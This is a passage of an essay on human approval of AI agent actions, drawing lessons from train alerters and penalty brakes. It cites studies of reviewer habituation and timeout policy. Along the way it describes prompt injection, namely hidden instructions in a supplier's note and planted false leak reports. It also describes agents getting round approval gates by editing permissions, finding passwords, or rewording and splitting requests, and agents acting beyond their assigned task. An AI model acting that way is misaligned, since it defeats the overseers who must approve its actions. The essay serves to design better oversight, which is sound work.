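In that calculation, a missed alarm makes a collapse about 9,000 times more likely. An administrator's silence at two in the morning is much less informative. She will miss nearly every message at that hour, whether she would have approved the request or refused it, so her silence is not evidence of either consent or refusal.

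She may also be awake and busy. Wang, Liu and Wang model this in Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, where several agents share one person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Suppose she looks at the questions in one five-minute period out of six, at random, and six agents ask at once. The last answer arrives after

$$\frac{6}{1/6} = 36$$

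periods on average, or three hours. At most one of the six agents can get an answer within five minutes, the timeout that several products use, although the person never ignores a question she has time for.

Agents can also cause the silence themselves when each is waiting for the other. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for running groups of agents, includes a check for this before a required wait begins. If a wait times out anyway, the system never counts the missing result as accepted. It keeps the question open and refers it to the responsible agent's superior, along with the original objective and the evidence so far. The superior can seek clarification, reassign the work or drop a dependency that no longer matters.

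The danger differs too, since a gate that holds the one unapproved action prevents that harm while the agent does something else.

### Where a stopped train is safe

The signals that protect a stopped train on the open line still depend on people. In December 1999 a power failure near Glenbrook, New South Wales, turned two successive signals red, as they were designed to do when power was lost. A long-distance train passed the first with permission and stopped at the second. The signaller then gave a commuter train permission to pass the first signal too. Its driver was going too fast to stop when the standing train came into view, and seven people died.

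Where a train stops also matters, as two fires in Japan's 13.9-kilometre Hokuriku Tunnel showed. At the time, the Japanese National Railways manual required drivers to stop at once if they learned of a fire. *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) compares what the two crews did.

On 6 December 1969 the crew of a sleeping-car train with about 500 people aboard found a fire in the generator car. The driver thought that stopping in the tunnel would hamper both the evacuation and the firefighting, so he broke the rule requiring him to stop and drove on while the crew moved passengers away from the fire. About seven minutes after the discovery, he stopped 300 metres beyond the tunnel. Firefighters put out the fire and nobody was hurt. The railway punished him for breaking the rule.

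On 6 November 1972 the dining car of another night train caught fire with about 760 people aboard. This driver obeyed the manual and stopped 5.3 kilometres into the tunnel, three minutes after passengers reported the fire. The crew failed to put it out and spent about half an hour trying to detach the burning car. They then decided to drive the front of the train out, but the power failed. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning and 714 were injured.

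Hisamune and Nakayama give the earlier punishment as one reason the second crew followed the rule. They estimate that the train could have left the tunnel in five to ten minutes. That is plausible, since the power stayed on for about 40 minutes after the first report. The fires started in different cars and may have spread differently, so the comparison cannot show that everyone would have lived. Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* adds that radio did not work in the tunnel and that the railway had no vehicle there that could run without overhead power.

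The railway then changed its manual to require drivers to leave a tunnel before stopping if their train could still run. It also withdrew the first driver's punishment. Its successor companies urge drivers not to stop in tunnels or on bridges, according to Mass Transit's *Sapporo*, but had no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in one.

Driving on is not always possible either. In 1996 a lorry-carrying train caught fire in the Channel Tunnel, where the policy was to keep going to the far end. A warning of a serious fault forced the driver to stop 19 kilometres in. Everyone survived because they could escape into a separate service tunnel.

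All these drivers were alert, and no vigilance device was involved. But an alerter has no information about tunnels, so if its timer runs out inside one, the train stops there.

### Stopping an agent partway

An agent can stop in a bad place as well. Suppose it is moving a shop's orders from an old database table to a new one. It copies the rows, switches the shop's software to the new table, checks the result and deletes the old table. If it stops while copying, the shop keeps using the old table and loses nothing. But if it stops when only half the shop's servers have switched, new orders are split between the two tables and become harder to reconcile every hour.

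Databases offer a partial remedy called a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A transaction works for a short change but usually not for a migration that lasts an afternoon, because leaving it open that long can block other work on the same data. The developer therefore has to identify the points between steps where the agent can stop safely, and place approval requests there.

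Before it stops, the agent also needs to know what it has done. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) considers agents that have acted but cannot tell whether the action worked, because a tool gave an unclear response or the change takes time to appear. It recommends that such an agent check again a limited number of times, without trying anything new. If an agent stops without checking, someone may have to work out in the morning which half of the servers it switched.

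### A deletion request at 18:00

Suppose the migration goes well. At 17:30 the agent switches the shop to the new table, and its checks pass. At 18:00 it asks for permission to delete the old table, which takes up 400 gigabytes. The administrator has just gone home and will be back at 09:00. The agent could wait, cancel the deletion, undo the migration or delete the old table anyway.

If storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month, waiting 15 hours to delete the old table costs about 82 cents. Nothing else depends on the deletion, so the shop trades as usual. When the administrator approves the request in the morning, the agent deletes the table.

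Once its request is approved, the agent should repeat its checks before running the command, since a colleague may have pointed a report at the old table overnight. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the held command in full and, after approval, resumes it with the same parameters. This ensures that the command that runs is the one the reviewer approved, but the database may have changed since the agent sent the request.

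Cancelling the step gives almost the same result, because the old table stays, at $40 a month, until somebody deals with it. However, a "yes" at 09:00 no longer does anything, and she has to start a new request. That is safer if the facts are likely to have changed overnight. But if nobody tells her that the step is outstanding, the table may sit there for a year, and someone may mistake it for the live one.

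Undoing the migration is riskier than either alternative. The old table lacks every order since 17:30. At 200 orders an hour, 100 are missing by 18:00, and the agent would have to copy them back. It would also be changing a live system a second time, without approval, after everyone had gone home. Undoing would have made more sense at 16:00, when the copy was half made and the shop still used the old table. The agent could have discarded the copy and lost only some computing time.

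Deleting the table without an answer saves 82 cents. If the migration dropped a column that the accountants need, the company must restore it from a backup, if it has one. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody needs the old table, $L$ the loss if it is gone and $C$ the cost of waiting. Deleting is better only if

$$pL < C$$

If the loss would be $10,000, the agent would need to be sure that the chance of it is below about one in 12,000. Its checks cannot establish that, because they can show only that the two tables match as the agent intended, not that the intention was right.

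*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, gives deleting a database as an example of an irreversible action that must trigger a request for approval. HiveMQ suggests asking whether someone can restore the previous state, how long that would take, and whether anything outside the system will act on the result before then. A deleted database can't be restored without a good backup.

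Asking earlier could have avoided the problem. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, because the person can answer while it works. This agent knew at noon that it would want to delete the old table. If it had asked at 14:00, the administrator could have approved the deletion on condition that the checks passed, or told it to keep the table for a month.

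### When waiting does the damage

Now suppose that at 18:00 the agent finds one of the company's access keys in a public code repository. Programs use the key as a password to the company's cloud account, so the agent asks for permission to revoke it. If it waits until 09:00, strangers have 15 hours to copy customer records, and nobody can get the copies back.

Revoking the key is easier to put right, because someone can issue a new one, but every program that uses it will fail until then. Suppose that waiting overnight carries a 30 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss, or $30,000 on average. If the shop's payments depend on the key and it earns $500 an hour, revoking costs $7,500 by morning, and the agent should do it. If the shop earns $5,000 an hour instead, revoking costs $75,000, and the agent should leave the key alone and try to wake someone.

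The agent may not know which programs use the key or what an hour of lost sales costs. The company does, and it can decide in advance, with time to think, which keys an agent may revoke without asking and which ones need a phone call. Engineers made the same kind of decision when they designed the penalty brake for moments when the driver cannot decide for himself.

Stopping a train reduces the danger because the moving train is the source of it. A leaked key stays in a repository even if the agent stops, so an agent that does nothing when its request goes unanswered has not failed safe in any useful sense.

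An emergency exception that lets an agent skip approval whenever it judges a matter urgent could be used when there is no emergency. For example, someone could plant a false report of a leak in a file the agent reads. The exception should therefore depend on evidence from outside the agent, such as an alert from a separate scanner that has matched the published key. It should cover only revoking access, never granting it or deleting data.

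### What to copy from the penalty brake

Four features of the penalty brake are worth copying even where stopping the whole agent is wrong.

When a train driver fails to respond, the equipment applies the brake whether or not he agrees. For agents, AWS recommends writing the rules on which actions need approval as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can execute anything. The gateway works only if the agent has no other way to carry out those actions. An agent that can edit its own permissions, or find an administrator's password on the disk, is in much the same position as the Canadian drivers who could disable their safety pedal with a valve.

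A driver cannot argue with the brake, and an agent should not be able to argue with an approval gate. This matters more for agents, because a penalty brake acts on a driver who has gone quiet, whereas an approval gate acts on an agent that is still running and can reword its request, split the deletion into smaller ones or look for another tool. If the gate follows a fixed rule, rewording the request will not change the result. But the Hokuriku rule was also fixed, and it was written without enough thought for long tunnels. People therefore need a way to overrule the gate at the time, through somebody on call, and the agent should not be able to overrule it.

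An alerter gives a warning before it brakes, and the warning works because the driver is sitting next to it. An administrator who is asleep will miss an agent's second email just as she missed the first. To be useful, the agent's warning has to use a different route, such as a phone call, and leave time for someone to respond. The agent can also use that time to reach a point where it can stop safely, which a train's alerter does not do.

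Getting the train moving again takes a deliberate act. An ordinary penalty brake holds until the train stops, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Alerters* lets drivers of Tier III trains, the fastest category, recover control sooner if they answer the alerter and also use the controls to command a brake application. Pressing the button by reflex is therefore not enough.

Similarly, a late reply to an agent should not by itself restart an expired request. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes giving each approval a deadline, a review package that nobody can alter, and a default set in advance for a timeout. The action may then proceed only within the scope that the person approved. After a timeout, the agent should send a new request that describes the current state of the database. The person restarting the agent should check what happened in between, which the operator at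 Symington Yard did not do before he reset his locomotive.

### Letting some agents continue

If every unanswered question stopped the whole agent, people would often come back in the morning to find no work done since early evening. Some would switch the approval gates off, as Canadian train drivers held down a tiring pedal with a brick. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic faults checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks. It also faults taking severe or irreversible actions, even if a user has asked for them.

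Another objection to stopping everything is that, while the administrator is asleep, an agent that has asked nothing is just as unsupervised as one waiting for an answer. Halting only the second seems arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues give the case for continuing a precise form. In their model an agent can work on parts of its task that do not depend on the answer, and the best policy never leaves it idle while such work remains. It can also search existing records for the missing information and withdraw its question if it finds it. If the records contain the answer with probability $p$, and each search finds an answer that is there with probability $\alpha$, then after $k$ failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

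$$q(k) = \frac{p\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8 per cent chance, so the agent should soon stop looking. In tests on 864 invented sets of three or four tasks, the researchers' method for coordinating searches, work and questions cut costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

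The model supports continuing with independent work, but not taking the action that the person has not approved. It penalizes delay, searching and interruptions but not doing the wrong thing, and it assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. It also concerns missing information, not missing permission. An agent may learn from old emails which time zone a sales report should use, and may even find out whether any program still reads the old table, but the records will not contain the administrator's permission to delete that table if she has never given it.

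*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, applies a similar standard. It does not count an agent as abstaining if the agent picks one of several ambiguous options without asking, or acts first and adds a warning afterwards.

An absent administrator is a risk all night, as the objection about supervision says. But the unanswered request is still evidence about the task, because it means the agent has reached something she had not allowed for. The rest of the task may differ from her expectations too. If the agent in the example goes on to migrate the customer table with the same mapping that dropped the accountants' column, it repeats the mistake on work that looked independent.

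A limit on unanswered work would meet both concerns. The agent could keep making disposable copies and drafts, but not switch live systems. After a set number of hours or unanswered requests, it would stop at the next safe point. No published figures show where that limit should be, and it probably differs between a migration and a sales report. An operator could start with a single night and a handful of requests, then check what share of the work people kept in the morning.

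## Whether a human reply shows that anyone is paying attention

When the administrator replies, the agent has its permission, but she may not have read the request. Railways had the same problem with alerters, which drowsy drivers can probably answer by reflex. How strongly a reply indicates attention depends on how differently attentive and inattentive people respond.

### What an answer is worth

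Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose that drivers are drowsy at 5 per cent of alarms, and that alert drivers answer 99 per cent of alarms and drowsy ones 90 per cent. The chance that a driver who has just answered is drowsy is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 0.046$$

The answer has lowered the chance from 5 per cent to about 4.6 per cent, which is almost no change. If he does not answer, it is

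$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

A missed alarm is worth acting on, but a button press is weak evidence that the driver is fit to drive for another minute.

In another invented example, a reviewer receives 1,000 requests from agents, 20 of them unsound. She reads one request in ten and approves the rest unread. Of those she reads, she refuses 90 per cent of the unsound requests and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the sound ones. She therefore refuses about four requests and approves 996, of which 18 are unsound. Her approval lowers the chance that a request is unsound only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent. If she had read all 1,000, it would have fallen to 0.2 per cent.

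A reviewer's approvals do not show whether she is reading every request or reading a tenth of them and approving the rest unread. She would approve 96 per cent of requests in the first case and 99.6 per cent in the second. Over an afternoon with 50 requests, she would refuse about two if she read them all and probably none if she read a tenth.

The informative response from a train driver is silence, but from a person reviewing an AI agent's request it is a refusal, which is good evidence that she has read the request.

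### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic, which has a stake in the result, ran the largest test of this. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, and the research vendor recorded the answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. If people who read such a prompt refuse it nine times in ten, as in the example, the testers were reading about one prompt in seven.

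About 17 per cent of testers refused early in a session, and about 5 per cent refused after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but testers who click through quickly also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more careless people from the start. The testers were also not protecting their own files. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making an automatic check the default, and a low human score supports that decision. Even so, the testers could have been several times more careful and still have missed half the commands.

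In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 American adults from outside the software industry as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to make a separate decision on every action approved 40 per cent of those that went beyond the task.

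Not all of those approvals were lapses. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well want. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling, so people were apparently reading at least some of the prompts.

People's own accounts fall somewhere between the findings of the two studies. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Of the 16 agent users described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the prompts carefully. These are self-reports, and people tend to overrate their own care.

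### Frequency, content and cost

An alerter's alarm is frequent, carries no information and interrupts the driver's work. Permission prompts can have all of these faults.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often either problem leads to harm.

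Answering requests interrupts the reviewer's own work. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests one by one defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A train driver who tires of the alarm can only answer it or let the train stop, unless he tampers with the device. Software usually lets users legitimately avoid the prompts by giving a standing approval, and many do. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in its programming agent start with the prompts switched off.

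When the agent proposes a plan instead of a single command, the same company's users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for permission requests. Plans come less often, give users more to judge and shape work they care about, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences matters most. Users may also reject a plan because they want changes, not because they caught a mistake. Still, the 39 per cent rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop reading whatever an agent sends them.

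### Asking less often

Railways reduced nuisance alarms by letting ordinary control movements reset the alerter. The equivalent for agents is sending a person fewer requests, but Yan's experiment suggests that this is not enough by itself.

A second group in that study, of 44 people, saw only ten prompts, because a language model had already let eight harmless actions through. The ten included all seven actions that went beyond the task, and participants approved 46 per cent of those seven, slightly more than the people who had seen all 18 prompts. A third group of 35 first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, always ask or never allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. They saw about 11 prompts each, and approved two-thirds of the actions beyond the task that reached them. After adjustment, their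 blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided everything one at a time.

Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not strictly random. A session of 18 prompts is also too short to wear anyone out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people whose prompts fall from hundreds to a handful, who ought to benefit most.

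How the software reduces the number of approval requests also matters. AWS recommends that a standing approval cover one specific command or resource and be easy to withdraw. It also recommends either excluding high-risk operations or asking about them again at intervals. Salerno and colleagues warn that when software learns rules from past decisions, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the administrator approves 30 deletions without reading them, a program that concludes she is happy with deletions will keep allowing ones she has never considered.

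An automatic reviewer can make a similar mistake. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic check had let through and found that the check had usually detected the danger. Its mistake was about consent, for instance treating one earlier approval as permission for something similar.

### Asking a question that needs thought

The small test of cognitive alerters did not settle whether they work. Approval requests have the advantage that they can make the reviewer think about the action itself, whereas a cognitive alerter has to give the driver a puzzle unrelated to the track.

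Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains the raw invoices, which the agent added several steps earlier.

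Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
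| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The reviewer could see from the last prompt that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. She had to compare this with the instructions herself.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from arranging it better is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people and the true difference, estimated at about 8 points after adjustment, could plausibly be zero. When the fault depended on a chain through several files, the log and the consequence prompt did equally badly, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. The test also makes all four prompts look better than they would in practice, because half the requests were bad, which soon gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious, and 12 decisions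 are too few to form a habit.

Better prompts take about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot would take more than six and a half hours to read, and the three left after automatic review would take under two minutes. Prompts that need thought are therefore practical only if software first removes most of the requests, and Yan's results suggest that this filtering does little good if the remaining prompts are easy to approve without thinking.

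### Activity as evidence of attention

On North American locomotives, moving the throttle counts as a response to the alerter. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to copy this rule for AI agents. In the study, 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks did not reveal, and participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 such tasks.

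Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Typing speed and mouse movement did not indicate who had found the mistake. Participants who fixed it spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for the others, probably because they were reading. An alerter based on keyboard activity would have flagged the more careful participants as inattentive.

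Participants' confidence was no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the mistake got through, they rated it at four or five out of five. Aboukhalil notes that locomotive drivers are also poor judges of how much fatigue affects their work.

If the administrator is typing in another window, she is awake and at her desk, so it is a good moment to send her an approval request. Her typing is not evidence that she has agreed to anything.

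Response time is more useful, but only when it is very short. Nobody can read a page of consequences in two seconds, so a log of approvals that fast would show that the reviewer isn't reading. A slow approval proves little, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. Dissanayake and colleagues did find that participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the mistake, but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

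### A second check that can refuse

Aboukhalil cut false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree before either could warn the driver. An approval system should usually do the opposite and let either the person or an automatic check block an action, so that it goes ahead only if both accept it.

In Anthropic's test, people who were barely reading added little to a good automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed. Together they would have stopped 943, which raises the rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

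That favours the program, but Anthropic's researchers had chosen single commands that were clearly dangerous. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person is most useful when they know something the check doesn't. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands, while the administrator may know that the accountants still use the old table.

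### Watching the reviewer

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded their participants' eye movements and heart rates, but neither reliably separated the people who caught a mistake from those who missed it. Inattention in a reviewer is harder to detect than sleep in a train driver, because closed eyelids are at least a sign of sleep, while a reviewer who approves without reading has her eyes open and may be looking straight at the prompt. Eye-tracking would also raise the same objections that train drivers have made, and it would be less reliable than a camera in a locomotive cab.

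Measuring what reviewers catch would be more direct. As Anthropic did with its testers, a company could occasionally send its staff a planted request that they should refuse but that does nothing if approved. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of such requests would catch at least three out of five about 99 times in 100, while one who catches 13.6 per cent would do so about twice in 100. Five planted requests are therefore enough to tell these two reviewers apart, but not to rank reviewers who are about equally careful.

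Planting requests might also sharpen attention, though perhaps not for long. Participants in the Python study fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from just six people. Staff may also resent planted requests, as Canadian National's managers feared with hidden speed checks, and employers would need to use the results to improve prompts rather than to dismiss people.

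### Content, irregular timing and many agents

People may well habituate less to approval requests than to alerters, because requests differ and some should be refused. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 per cent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected.

Richer content does not prevent drift, however. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. The number of comments they left on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from their earliest tenth of reviews to their latest.

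Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. They may have been right to trust the agents more, since the agents improved during 2025, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. The fall in comments suggests less inspection, though better code would also attract fewer comments. Reviewers may also have had more work. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a longer queue.

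The comparison with trains overstates how much attention an approval shows, because the person approving may have more to watch than a driver does. A driver controls one train on a memorised route. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four agents working at once and checks on them when he needs to, though he goes back to reviewing each item himself when the work affects other teams.

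If four agents each ask for approval every five minutes, the engineer gets a request every 75 seconds, about as often as an alerter sounds on a quiet line. At 33 seconds each, reading them would take 44 per cent of his time, and he would have to recall the details of a different task for each one. Halving the number of requests per agent doesn't reduce his load if he then runs eight agents, so a limit has to cover all the requests one person receives.
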